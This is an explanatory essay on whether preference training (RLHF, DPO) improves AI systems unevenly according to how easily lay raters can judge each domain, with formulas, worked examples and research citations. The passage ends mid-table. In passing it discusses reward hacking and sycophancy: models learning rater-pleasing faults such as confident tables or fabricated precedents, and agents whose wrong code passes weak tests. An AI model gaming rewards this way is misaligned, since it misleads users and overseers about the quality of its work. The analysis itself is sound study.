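# Does preference training advance capabilities unevenly according to how easily each domain is evaluated?

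## How preference training works and what the prediction says

Preference training is a stage in making chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude. A rater reads two answers to the same request and picks the one that seems better, and developers use many thousands of these choices to train the model to give the kind of answer raters prefer. The method therefore depends on raters being able to tell which answer is better. A person with no training in finance can tell a stiff letter from a graceful one, but may have no way to tell a sound valuation of a company from a faulty one. Preference training should therefore produce faster improvement in work that lay raters can judge than in work that only experts can judge. If this prediction holds, the polish of a model's prose is a poor guide to the quality of its legal or financial advice.

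### The stages of training

Every chat model begins as a base model. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a base model as a next-token predictor trained on large-scale web text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. This first stage of training is called pretraining, and Lambert credits it with the model's world knowledge, fluency and broad capabilities. Given the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was", a base model continues the sentence, but it doesn't consistently answer questions.

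Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) supplies that habit. Developers collect example answers and train the model to imitate them. Preference training usually follows, and OpenAI set the pattern for it in 2022 with InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports using about 13,000 prompts for SFT. About 33,000 were used to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how highly raters would score an answer, and 31,000 to train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. These last two steps make up reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

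Developers have since added a fourth stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Its reward comes from an automatic check, such as the answer key to a mathematics problem or the test suite for a program, with no raters involved. RLVR was a small part of training at first. For Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, Lambert counts roughly a million SFT examples, a million preference pairs and only about 10,000 RLVR prompts. In DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, RLVR became the main stage, and preference reward models were used near the end to refine the result.

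### One comparison, from the rater to the model

Given a request such as "rewrite this letter gracefully", the model writes two versions and a rater chooses the one they prefer. Some interfaces also record how strongly the rater prefers it. Anthropic's early raters used an eight-point scale that did not allow ties, but Lambert notes that the developers still reduced each judgement to one chosen and one rejected answer. The rater only has to prefer one answer to the other, so both may be wrong. For example, a rater comparing two valuations may be picking the better presented of two bad numbers.

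The developers then fit the reward model, which gives each answer a single score, r. The fit rests on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, and Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, calls it the backbone of reward modelling:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns a gap between two scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of one point gives 73%, and a gap of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising this loss, averaged over all pairs:

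loss = −log σ(r(A) − r(B))

If the reward model already scores A one point above B, the loss on this pair is 0.31 and the correction is small. If it scores A one point below B, the loss is 1.31 and the correction is nearly three times as large.

The loss has no term for real quality, so it fits people's choices in the same way whether or not they are right. Suppose a hundred people compare the same two answers, and A is better. If 73 of them choose A, the best-fitting gap is one point in A's favour. If they split evenly, as people do when they are guessing, the gap is zero and the pair gives no information about which answer is better. If only 27 choose A, because B has some attractive fault, the gap is one point in B's favour.

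In the last step the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left alone, this process can drift into text that scores well and reads badly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting point. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, write the goal in a form equivalent to this:

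maximise: average r(y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here y is an answer, π is the model being trained, and π₀ is the model before this training, usually the SFT model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π's probabilities have moved from π₀'s, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. The exact solution multiplies the old probability of each answer by e^(r(y)/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. With β at 0.5, a one-point advantage in reward multiplies the ratio of A's probability to B's by about seven. An answer that the SFT model would almost never write stays rare unless its reward is enormous, so this stage mostly changes which of its existing abilities a model displays.

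Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same goal by a shorter route. The solution above links reward and probability, so one can turn it round and write the reward as β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) plus a constant. The constant is the same for both answers to a request and cancels when one subtracts the two rewards. Putting the result into the Bradley–Terry loss gives

DPO loss = −log σ(β log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − β log(π(B)/π₀(B)))

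which trains the language model on the recorded pairs directly. There is no separate reward model, and the model need not write new answers during training. This saves a good deal of computing, at the price of learning only from answers that somebody collected beforehand. The dependence on the rater's choice is the same.

Lambert prints what one Tülu 3 model wrote about RLHF before and after DPO. The two answers contain similar information, but the later one is longer and has numbered points and bold headings.

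### Who the raters are

The labellers for InstructGPT were 40 contractors. OpenAI hired them through Upwork and Scale AI, according to *Structured Like a Language Model* (2022), and chose them by a screening test. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure aligns a model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly these labellers and OpenAI's own researchers. The requests suited such a group fairly well. Of the prompts for the reward model, 45.6% asked the model to generate text, 11.2% were brainstorming and 6.6% were rewriting. These categories describe the form of a request rather than its subject, so they may include some legal or financial work.

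Users also act as raters. ChatGPT has at times shown people two answers and asked which they prefer, and the website Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) lets visitors vote between two models. Companies use some of these votes only to compare models, but the votes can also serve as training data. Ivison and colleagues trained models on 20,465 Arena comparisons from 2023 and on 34,269 from 2024.

Lambert reports that professional workforces now produce the preference data for the most popular models, under contracts for which $500,000 is a small sum. "Professional" here means paid, and these workforces need not include lawyers or accountants. The clearest public figures on experts are for people who write test questions. Lambert's *Lecture 12* gives an average of 14 years' industry experience for the people who wrote GDPval, a test built from office work, and more than seven years for those who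 wrote APEX, who came from firms such as Goldman and McKinsey. The laboratories do not publish how many people with that level of experience compare answers for training.

The newest raters are language models. Lambert estimates in *Lecture 7* that a human comparison costs between one and ten dollars or more and an AI judgement less than a cent, and writes that AI feedback "became the default" after some early debate. Much of the published data comes from AI judges. GPT-4 supplied the ratings in UltraFeedback, one of the most widely used sets, and *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes giving language models nearly the same guidelines as its human annotators, with up to eight worked examples. The leading laboratories still guard their human data as a competitive advantage.

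AI judges complicate the prediction because a model trained on thousands of annual reports may spot an error in a valuation that a lay rater would miss. But AI judges also consistently favor certain kinds of answers. Lambert cites a rule of thumb that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise but more bias. Averaging over many comparisons tends to remove noise but not a shared bias, which passes into the reward model.

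Judges often disagree about which response is better. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used an independent reward model to score five open preference datasets. In four of them, the model agreed with the recorded choice on only 70–80% of pairs. It agreed more often on the fifth, which is all code, perhaps because a missing feature or a syntax error is easy to spot. This fits the prediction only loosely, because two judges can agree and both be wrong.

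### The prediction in two requests

A lay rater can read two versions of a letter in a minute, and much of what makes a letter graceful is the impression it leaves on such a reader. A request to "value this company" is harder for the same rater to judge. One valuation might subtract the company's debts before stating what its shares are worth, while another leaves out the debts but has a neat table and a confident summary. An analyst would reject the second, but a rater who does not know that debts matter may well choose it. The reward model will then give higher scores to tables and confident summaries.

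The prediction is that if one SFT model is trained on equal numbers of comparisons for letters and valuations, all from the same lay raters, real quality will rise more for the letters, as the best available judges would score it. The lay raters' ratings may rise equally for both.

The prediction is about what preference training adds, so a model could still be excellent at valuation for other reasons, such as the financial text in its pretraining. The prediction also doesn't cover every sense of "easy to evaluate". A program can check code and mathematics that a lay rater can't understand, and "verifier's law" uses that sense when it conjectures that the easier a task is to verify, the more readily AI masters it.

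### Earlier warnings

Preference training grew out of the optimistic assumption that judging an answer is much easier than writing one. Its first uses with language models suited that assumption. The work that InstructGPT built on applied the method to continuing a text in a given style and to summarising, and a rater can largely judge both by reading.

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, had already argued in *What failure looks like* (2019) that machine learning would increase people's power to get what they can measure, and would do less for goals that are hard to measure. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, restated the argument as a sequence of claims, first that easily measured goals are already easier to pursue, and then that machine learning is especially good at pursuing them. In the comments on the original essay, Carl Shulman quoted an older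 passage in which Christiano imagined a reward function fitted to human scores and predicted a growing gap between a "world which looks appealing on screen" and a "world which is good".

Christiano wrote about a whole society losing control of its future. The claim about letters and valuations is much narrower and could be true even if his is false. An early objection to his essay applies to both claims. Machine learning also does better where data is plentiful, so there may be no reason to single out ease of measurement. The web is full of letters, while careful valuations tend to stay in private files. A model may therefore be better at letters than valuations because of pretraining, so a fair test has to compare the same model before and after preference training.

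Five years later, Jan Leike, a team lead on InstructGPT, applied the worry more directly to RLHF in a talk titled *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Leike, 2024). Leike described experiments at OpenAI in which a small model stood in for the human rater. The researchers trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new data, and trained a much larger model on those imperfect labels. The large model clearly outperformed the small one on a range of ordinary language tasks, but it gained very little on predicting which answer people prefer, which is the task of a reward model. Leike concluded that if the same holds for human raters and future models, those models will end up "severely under elicited", able to do better work than their training brings out. Leike called this reasoning by analogy and thought that in 2024 people could usually still tell a good answer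 from a bad one. Leike's concern was that raters would fall behind as models improve, but a lay rater judging a company valuation may already be behind.

### Three premises

The prediction follows only if three things are true.

1. Lay raters judge some kinds of work more accurately than others. Accuracy here means how often a rater prefers the answer that is really better, which one can estimate by asking experts about the same pairs. The premise fails if lay raters turn out to be as unreliable about prose as about finance. It also loses much of its force if AI judges have taken over and are equally good at both.

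2. Training raises real quality in proportion to how well ratings track it. Transfer between tasks could upset this. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT could answer questions about code, and could sometimes follow instructions in other languages, although both were very rare in its fine-tuning data. If a habit such as reading the request carefully carries over from letters to valuations, valuations will improve even though no rater could judge them.

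3. Preference training contributes enough to overall progress for the difference to show. In 2022 this looked safe. OpenAI's labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion, although that result measures ratings and part of the credit belongs to SFT. The preference stage has more company now. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, describe a shift to large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning problems in 2025. In 2026 several developers went on to train separate specialist models and merge their skills into one, with more than ten specialists for DeepSeek V4. A specialist trained on financial problems with known answers could close a gap that preference training had opened, and the finished model's benchmark scores would show only the sum of the two.

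## What it means for a task to be easy to evaluate

The prediction about letters and valuations depends on whether a lay rater can tell which answer is better. "Easy to evaluate" can also mean that raters agree with each other, that a machine can check the result, or that checking takes less effort than doing the work. A task can have some of these properties without the others, so someone who expects AI to improve fastest where machines can check the work will make a different forecast from someone who expects it to improve fastest where lay raters can tell which answer is better.

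### Four properties

Lay raters are accurate on a task if they usually prefer the better answer, as experts would judge it.

Researchers can measure how often raters make the same choice without knowing the right answer, but this agreement rate doesn't show how often the raters are right. Suppose two raters independently choose between two answers, and each is right with probability p. They agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is about 61% whether p is 0.73 or 0.27. The lower value could occur when an attractive fault misleads most people.

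Code comments show how work can look better than it is. *Vibe Coding*, a review of AI-assisted programming (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh et al., 2026), cites a study by Guelman and colleagues in which AI-written comments were rated as good as or better than the developers' own in 86.5% of cases. Kang and colleagues found inaccurate statements in about a fifth of the comments written by earlier models.

Raters can also disagree without anyone being wrong. If 60% of readers prefer one story and 40% prefer another, a checker that always gives the same verdict will contradict at least 40% of them. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves more generally that no fixed checker can be perfectly accurate when such disagreement can't be eliminated. Preference training can still learn what most readers like, but it needs more comparisons than it would if they agreed.

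A task is machine-checkable if a program can mark the result right or wrong. The clearest case is a proof in a formal language, because a small program can confirm that every step follows from the rules. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) points out that flattery can't influence a proof checker. Other automatic checks are weaker. A test suite runs a program on a limited set of inputs, so the program can pass and still be wrong on others. Michels and colleagues describe an audit of the 30 best AI agents on SWE-bench, a benchmark that asks for repairs to real software. The audit found that about one in five of the repairs marked as solved was wrong but had passed weak tests.

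A task is easier to check than to do when judging a result takes less time or skill than producing it. The AI researcher Jason Wei gives Sudoku as an example in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, an essay from July 2025. Wei also lists exceptions. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes as much work as adding them, though a computer can do either instantly. Fact-checking an essay may take longer than writing it.

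How hard an answer is to check also depends on what the checker has. With an answer key, a program can mark an answer to a competition mathematics problem by comparing two expressions. Kim argues in *Rethinking Verifiability* that without the key, checking is almost as hard as solving, because the checker needs the derivation as well as the answer. RLVR uses the key during training, in the hope that the model will learn to solve problems that have no key. Kim describes ordinary RLHF as the case where the checker sees only the model's answer.

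Two studies of AI systems measured the difference between checking an answer and producing one. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) counts how many times a model has to use a tool, such as a search engine, to find an obscure fact and to check a proposed answer. Checking usually took fewer tool uses, and the gap widened as the questions got harder. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), Lu, Teehan and colleagues had 37 models solve problems and judge solutions. They measured how much more often the answers a judge accepted were right, compared with all answers. If 60% of all answers are right and 75% of accepted ones are, the gain is 15 points. Gains were consistently higher on a group of mathematical and logical tasks. Models that were better at solving problems also tended to be more accurate judges, which suggests that checking often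 needs some of the same skill as solving. If people are similar, a lay rater who can't value a company will struggle to judge someone else's valuation.

### Six tasks compared

The entries below are estimates for typical cases. Measuring how lay raters evaluate legal and financial answers could change some of them. "Doing" means a competent person doing the task.

| Task | Are lay raters accurate? | Do raters agree? | Can a machine check it? | Does checking cost less than doing? |
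|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stylish paragraph | Mostly, since style is partly its effect on readers | Often | No | Yes, but the paragraph is short anyway |
| Short story | Unclear | Less often, since tastes differ | No | Yes, minutes of reading against days of writing |
| Legal memo | No, a missed precedent doesn't show | Lawyers do on plain errors, less on judgement | In parts, such as whether a cited case exists | Somewhat, but a full check repeats much of the research |
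| Company valuation | No | Analysts do on plain errors, less on assumptions | Only the arithmetic | For plain errors, but not for assumptions |
| Computer-checked proof | No, few people can read it | Yes, once the checker has run | Yes | Yes, by a wide margin |
| Working website | For what appears on screen | Mostly on function, less on looks | In parts, with tests | For visible functions, but not for hidden faults |

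Wei's claim that any layperson can quickly verify whether a site like Instagram is working is true of the parts a visitor sees, but other faults are harder to spot. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, describes one in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (Karpathy, 2026). A coding agent working on Karpathy's app MenuGen matched payments to customers' accounts by email address, although a customer may pay with one address and log in with another. A tester who used the same address for both would not notice the problem.

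Valuation is difficult even for experts. A common method estimates the cash a company will produce and discounts it, since money later is worth less than money now. If next year's cash flow is $10 million and it then grows at a constant rate g for ever, with a discount rate of 8%, the company is worth

value = $10 million / (0.08 − g)

With growth of 2% the value is $167 million, and with 3% it is $200 million. Two competent analysts could easily differ by one percentage point on growth, and therefore by 20% on the value, without either making a mistake.

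Even the eventual outcome often fails to show which valuation was better. Suppose 2% is the better estimate, but luck spreads the outcome around $167 million with a standard deviation of 40%. The outcome will then be closer to the better valuation only about 60% of the time. It would take roughly 70 independent pairs of valuations like this to have a 95% chance that most of the outcomes favour the better analyst, and each outcome may take years to arrive. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) uses "shaky verification" to describe fields where people can produce something long before they can check it. One of its examples is the collateralized debt obligation, a security built from a pool of loans, in the years before the 2008 crash.

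The fairest way to judge a valuation is by whether it was sound given what people knew at the time, and analysts can do that without waiting to see how the company performs. They will reliably notice if someone forgot to subtract the company's debts, but they may disagree about the growth rate. A test of lay raters should use valuations with plain errors, so that their judgments can be compared with a right answer.

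### Verifier's law

Wei proposes as "verifier's law" that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. A task is verifiable to the extent that it meets five conditions:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees what good solutions are.
2. Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scale: one can check many solutions at the same time.
4. Low noise: the result of the check tracks the quality of the solution as closely as possible.
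5. Continuous reward: one can easily rank many solutions to the same problem, instead of only passing or failing them.

Wei's explanation is that a neural network learns by making many small corrections, and tasks like these allow a large number of them, each containing a lot of information.

Wei's conditions don't match any one of the four properties exactly. Wei defines objective truth as agreement, but people can agree on a wrong answer, so the low-noise condition has to ensure accuracy. Although Wei's essay opens with the gap between checking and doing, none of the conditions requires checking to be easier. Adding 900-digit numbers meets them all, even though checking the sum takes as much work as computing it. In practice, the law applies mostly to tasks that machines can check, because people can rarely judge thousands of solutions in seconds.

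Karpathy made a similar claim in *Verifiability*, a post from November 2025. He argues that AI does best on tasks it can practise, which requires being able to start again, make many attempts and receive an automatic reward for each. He expects rapid progress in mathematics and code, possibly beyond the best experts, and slower progress in creative and strategic work.

Taken literally, Karpathy's conditions also cover preference training, since a reward model can automatically score any number of new attempts. But its scores may be noisy, because they may track real quality for letters but not for valuations. According to both the lay-rater prediction and verifier's law, then, training improves whatever the reward tracks, but the two differ on where to find the accurate rewards that matter most.

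A task can be easy for a program to evaluate but hard for people, or the other way around. Lay raters comparing two long formal proofs, one with a hidden gap, would be guessing, so preference training on their choices should teach a model little about proving theorems. A proof checker, however, rejects the faulty proof every time. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* cites Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof as evidence that AI systems can improve themselves when they have such a reliable check. Ordinary readers can judge whether a paragraph is stylish, but no program can mark it right or wrong.

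### The circularity objection

Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. But Wei notes that virtually all popular benchmarks of the past ten years meet every condition except continuous reward, and that other benchmarks would struggle to become popular. The list of solved benchmarks therefore contains almost no hard-to-check tasks for comparison, and it would look much the same if AI had improved equally at everything.

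A separate review, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), supports Wei's description of the benchmarks and so strengthens the objection. It examined 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching, where a program compares the model's answer with a stored one. Only 1.8%, about eight benchmarks, relied on human ratings alone.

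This doesn't make the law false, or true by definition. Models could remain poor at a machine-checkable task despite training, and on some tasks they have for a while. BigCodeBench tests whether a model can write programs that use many different software libraries. In August 2026 Michels and colleagues put the best scores at around 60%, against a human baseline of 97%. A defender of the law can reply that models will eventually solve the benchmark, but Wei does give a rough deadline, predicting that AI will solve any solvable problem that meets all five conditions "in the next few years".

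Missing measurements can also lead people to assume that a domain lags. Michels and colleagues conclude that verifiability, not difficulty, determines how well AI does at different programming tasks. They list user interface design among the weaker areas, but they also report that no peer-reviewed work has measured the quality of the interfaces that current models produce, so nobody can tell whether interfaces lag behind.

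*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a fair test. It examines which of 60 benchmarks had become saturated, meaning that their scores no longer separate the top models. The 28 benchmarks with fixed answer choices were no more saturated than the 31 that call for open-ended answers. A benchmark's age and number of test questions were better predictors. This is at best mild evidence against the law, because an open-ended answer may be a number or a program that a machine can still check, and the study left out benchmarks with ambiguous scoring. A benchmark can also count as saturated when the top models all do equally badly.

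One way to avoid this circularity is to rate tasks for verifiability before looking at progress. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) took the first step by having a language model rate 17,951 tasks from US occupations for how feasible it would be to train AI on them by reinforcement learning. The ratings did not use benchmark results. Data entry and proofreading came near the top. Writers and editors are among the occupations whose digital tasks score high on an older index of AI exposure but low on this one. Nobody has yet compared the ratings with later automation.

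Even that comparison would not isolate machine-checking. The verification scale runs from tasks that need "rare experts who disagree" to tasks a program can check, so it mixes expertise, agreement and machine-checking. A single factor also accounts for 69% of the variation across this scale and seven others, including how easily one can simulate the work.

Developers also choose what to train on. The summary of Karpathy's 2026 talk, which a language model wrote at his request, gives a rough formula that multiplies verifiability by training attention, data coverage and economic value. Code is checkable, plentiful and valuable, so we can't tell from its progress alone which of these factors mattered.

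### Two rival predictions

The two views make different predictions about finished models:

- Lay-judgeable work improves fastest. Real quality rises most on tasks where lay raters are accurate, whether or not a machine can check them.
- Machine-checkable work improves fastest. Real quality rises most on tasks with a fast and accurate automatic check, whether or not a lay rater can understand them.

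Comparing progress across fields requires a common measure, because ten points on a mathematics test and ten points on a writing test are not equivalent. One could choose tasks in each field that an older model does well half the time, then measure how often a newer model does them well. The best available judge in each field would grade both models' work, which might mean a proof checker for proofs and a panel of experienced editors for prose.

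Both views could still be right about their own stage of training, with preference training helping prose most and RLVR helping proofs most. Comparing finished models shows only which effect is larger, so it can't replace testing models before and after preference training.

Comparing prose with formal proof tests the two predictions most clearly, because the lay-rater view predicts faster progress in prose and verifier's law predicts faster progress in proofs. Code with thorough hidden tests and mathematics problems with answer keys belong with proofs, since a machine can mark them and most lay raters cannot. Both views predict slow progress in legal memos and valuations, so if these improve as fast as prose and proofs, that would count against both. The parts of a website need to be assessed separately, because lay raters can judge how a page looks, while automatic tests can check whether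 its payments reach the right account.

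## When raising the rating raises the real quality

The second premise of the prediction is that training raises real quality in proportion to how well ratings track it. For light training, this follows from the mathematics of RLHF. But the gain also depends on how much the model's answers vary in quality and in reward, so accurate raters alone don't guarantee a large gain. Under heavy training, the proportional relationship no longer holds, and real quality can fall while the ratings keep rising.

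### From rewards to quality

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the exact solution to the RLHF objective as

π(y) = π₀(y) × e^(βr(y)) / Z

As before, π₀(y) and π(y) are the probabilities of answer y before and after preference training, and r(y) is its reward. Z is the average of e^(βr) over the old model's answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities sum to 1. From here on, β is the strength of training, the reciprocal of the penalty weight called β in the earlier formula.

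Now take any property of an answer that one can express as a number, such as its length, and call it g. Its average after training is the old average of g × e^(βr), divided by Z. Subtracting the old average of g gives

change in average g = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z

Cov is the covariance, which measures how much two quantities rise and fall together across the old model's answers. It equals the average of their product minus the product of their averages. If longer answers tend to earn higher rewards, the covariance of length and reward is positive, and training makes answers longer whether or not anyone wanted longer answers.

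When β is small, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr and Z is close to 1. Adding a constant doesn't affect a covariance, so the 1 drops out:

change in average g ≈ β × Cov(g, r)

Real quality is also a property of an answer, so it can take the place of g. A covariance equals the correlation between two quantities multiplied by the spread of each, which gives

gain in real quality ≈ β × ρ × s_q × s_r

The correlation ρ runs from −1 to 1 and measures how well the reward tracks real quality. The spread of quality, s_q, and the spread of rewards, s_r, are standard deviations. All three are measured across different answers to the same request, because the model learns nothing from a reward model that gives every answer to an easy question the same high score and every answer to a hard question the same low score.

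If the other factors are equal across subjects, the gain is proportional to ρ, as the premise requires.

### A worked example

For illustration, suppose experts mark answers out of 100, the quality of a model's answers to a typical request has a spread of 10 points, the rewards have a spread of 1, and β is 0.5. The gain is then 5 points times the correlation.

Correlations are hard to picture, but one can convert them into the chance that the reward picks the better of two answers. If quality and reward follow a joint normal distribution, that chance is

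P = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

with the angle in radians and π the usual 3.14.

| Source of the ratings | Correlation ρ | Chance of picking the better answer | Gain in real quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay raters on prose | 0.6 | 70% | 3 points |
| Lay raters on legal advice | 0.1 | 53% | 0.5 points |
| Lawyers on legal advice | 0.4 | 63% | 2 points |

Lawyers pick the better of two legal answers only ten percentage points more often than the lay raters do, but replacing the lay raters with lawyers quadruples the gain. This is because the gain depends on the margin over 50%, which rises from about 3 points to 13. For the same reason, a reward that is right 60% of the time yields only about half the gain of one that is right 70% of the time.

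A developer could also get 2 points from the lay raters by training four times as hard, with β at 2. But for normally distributed rewards, the KL divergence between the old model and the new one is (β × s_r)²/2, so it would be 16 times as large. Expert ratings therefore produce the same improvement with much less disturbance to the model's other behavior.

The correlation can also be negative. If attractive faults caused the reward to pick the better answer only 27% of the time, ρ would be about −0.66 and training would lower real quality by 3.3 points. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, treats RLHF as the same kind of reweighting and likewise concludes that it helps when the reward is well specified and can amplify the error when it isn't. Gans adds that even with an accurate reward, training a model towards one fixed balance of aims makes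 it less useful to people who want a different one.

### Random errors and shared errors

The formula uses the reward model's correlation, which can be much higher than any single rater's because the model pools many people's choices. Suppose one lay rater's impression of a legal answer has a correlation of 0.1 with its quality. If the rest of the impression is particular to that rater, such as the effect of haste or guesswork, the average impression of 100 such raters has a correlation of about 0.71. If the rest is something all the raters share, such as a liking for confident summaries, the correlation stays at 0.1 however many raters there are. In the example above, the gain would be 3.5 points in the first case and 0.5 in the second. Predicting the effect of training on lay raters' choices therefore requires knowing both how often individual raters are right and whether they make the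 same mistakes.

Developers rarely collect 100 opinions on one pair of answers, but a reward model can average over many similar pairs. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, tested this with a large reward model standing in for real quality. They trained smaller reward models on up to 300,000 of the large model's comparisons and used them to select answers. When random noise reversed 33.6% of the labels, the gain in real quality still grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, nearly the same pattern as without the added noise. The noise was independent from one label to the next, so the experiment did not test the effect of a bias shared across labels.

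Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that raters who work under the same stressful conditions may develop the same bias, for example towards answers that offer quick emotional support. They propose a way to test this hypothesis, but nobody has yet measured the effect.

*Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) compared the two kinds of error more directly. The researchers trained models to predict human ratings from the scores of several AI judges, then corrupted some of the ratings. With random errors in 30% of the ratings, the models still explained more than half of the variation. Systematic distortions in half the ratings did more damage, lowering the figure to below 40%, but the comparison is loose because the amounts of corruption differ. In preference training, the dangerous bias is one towards a particular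 kind of answer. One of the distortions tested would be harmless there, because a rater who scores everything two points too high still prefers the same answer of any two.

Reward models can add such a bias themselves, so better raters would not fully solve the problem. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined surface features that reward models tend to overvalue. On average, these features correlated at +0.36 with the trained models' preferences and −0.12 with people's.

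### When answers or rewards barely differ

Even with enough data to average them out, random errors shrink the differences between rewards. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives the arithmetic for the Bradley–Terry formula. If raters become twice as noisy, their accuracy on a pair they used to judge correctly 90% of the time drops to 75%, and the best-fitting gap between the two rewards falls from 2.2 to 1.1. The reward model still ranks the answers correctly, but halving the spread of rewards also halves the gain from light training.

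Where raters guess more, the rewards are flatter and the model learns less, even if the raters are unbiased. Developers could double β to compensate if this happened equally in every subject, but a training run that covers many subjects normally uses one β for all of them.

Label quality varies widely. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 3.6% of labels are unreliable in HelpSteer, 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP, three public datasets of human preferences. A statistical procedure flagged these labels, so some may reflect honest differences of taste. The figures also compare datasets rather than subjects. The paper notes that complex or ambiguous requests produce more disagreement, which would shrink the difference in reward between better and worse answers on the kind of work that needs an expert.

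*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that flat rewards can slow improvement in real quality even when they rank answers correctly. The researchers treated one strong reward model as the measure of real quality and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model against several other rewards, all on the same scale. One of these ranked every pair of answers correctly, but the researchers had shrunk the gaps between its scores. Real quality rose much more slowly under this reward than under rewards that ranked only 59–66% of the model's own answer pairs correctly.

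After one pass through the training data, the variance of the rewards correlated at 0.83 with the gain in real quality. A measure combining variance and accuracy correlated at 0.94, consistent with a formula in which both matter. The experiment included few reward models, and one was built to make accuracy look unhelpful, so the exact figures mean little. Accuracy mattered more in longer runs, where real quality levelled off sooner under the imperfect rewards and could start to fall.

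The spread of quality sets a harder limit. If a model has never learned to discount future cash flows, all its valuations will be bad, and a panel of experienced analysts could only choose the least bad. Aouad and colleagues prove a ceiling of this kind for a simplified model in which the quality of answers follows a normal distribution:

gain ≤ s_q × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a request. In the worked example K is 0.125, so with plenty of data the most that training can gain is 5 points, with a perfect rater. If the spread of quality were 1 point instead of 10, training with a perfect rater would gain half a point, no more than it gained with lay raters of legal advice earlier.

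More data helps slowly. If every comparison is relevant to every request, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data by about 37%.

Differences in the spread of quality could reverse the prediction. A strong model's letters may all be well written already, while its legal memos still range from sound to disastrous. Suppose the spread is 2 points for the letters and 30 for the memos, with everything else as in the example. The letters then gain 0.6 points from accurate ratings, and the memos gain 1.5 points from inaccurate ones. The prediction is most reliable for models whose answers vary about equally in both subjects. It may have described the models of 2022 better than current ones.

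### Distinct preferences in DPO

Models trained with DPO also learn some preferences faster than others. In *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback*, Im and Li (2024) trained Llama-2-7B to say whether it would make various statements. Each set of 1,000 statements concerned one trait or belief, such as agreeableness, and half of the statements matched that trait or belief. They call a preference distinguishable if the model's internal representations of the statements it should accept are far from those of the statements it should reject.

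Training loss fell faster when the preference was more distinguishable, and this also held for a second model, Mistral-7B. Im and Li also prove an upper bound on how far the last layer's weights can move in a given number of steps. The bound is higher for more distinguishable preferences.

The effect persisted when two traits were trained together. The first DPO update follows the difference between accepted and rejected statements, averaged over all the traits. A trait with a large difference has more influence on this average and improves quickly. A trait with a small difference can still improve if its difference points in a similar direction, which is one way training on letters might improve valuations. If its difference points the opposite way, training on the other trait makes that trait worse.

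These experiments used yes-or-no answers with consistent labels and measured training loss, so they don't show that the quality of longer answers would improve at different rates. A preference can also be easy to distinguish and still be wrong. When comparing two valuations, a model can probably distinguish a neat table much more easily than a missing deduction for debt. If the result carries over, a model trained with DPO will learn to add tables before it learns to subtract debts.

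### Too much training

The gain formula would hold at any strength of training if quality and reward followed a joint normal distribution. It fails because a few rare answers can receive very high rewards without being good. Shapira and colleagues construct an example in which such answers reverse the direction of change as training gets stronger, and real quality can reverse in the same way.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model writes legal memos. Half of its memos are sound, with a quality of 70 and a reward of 1. Another 49.9% are careless, with a quality of 50 and a reward of 0. The remaining 0.1% are brilliantly argued but rely on a precedent that doesn't exist. Their quality is 0, but lay raters love them and their reward is 5.

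| Strength of training β | Average reward | Share of memos with the false precedent | Average real quality | Quality according to the light-training formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51 | 0.1% | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.9% | 61.9 | 62.3 |
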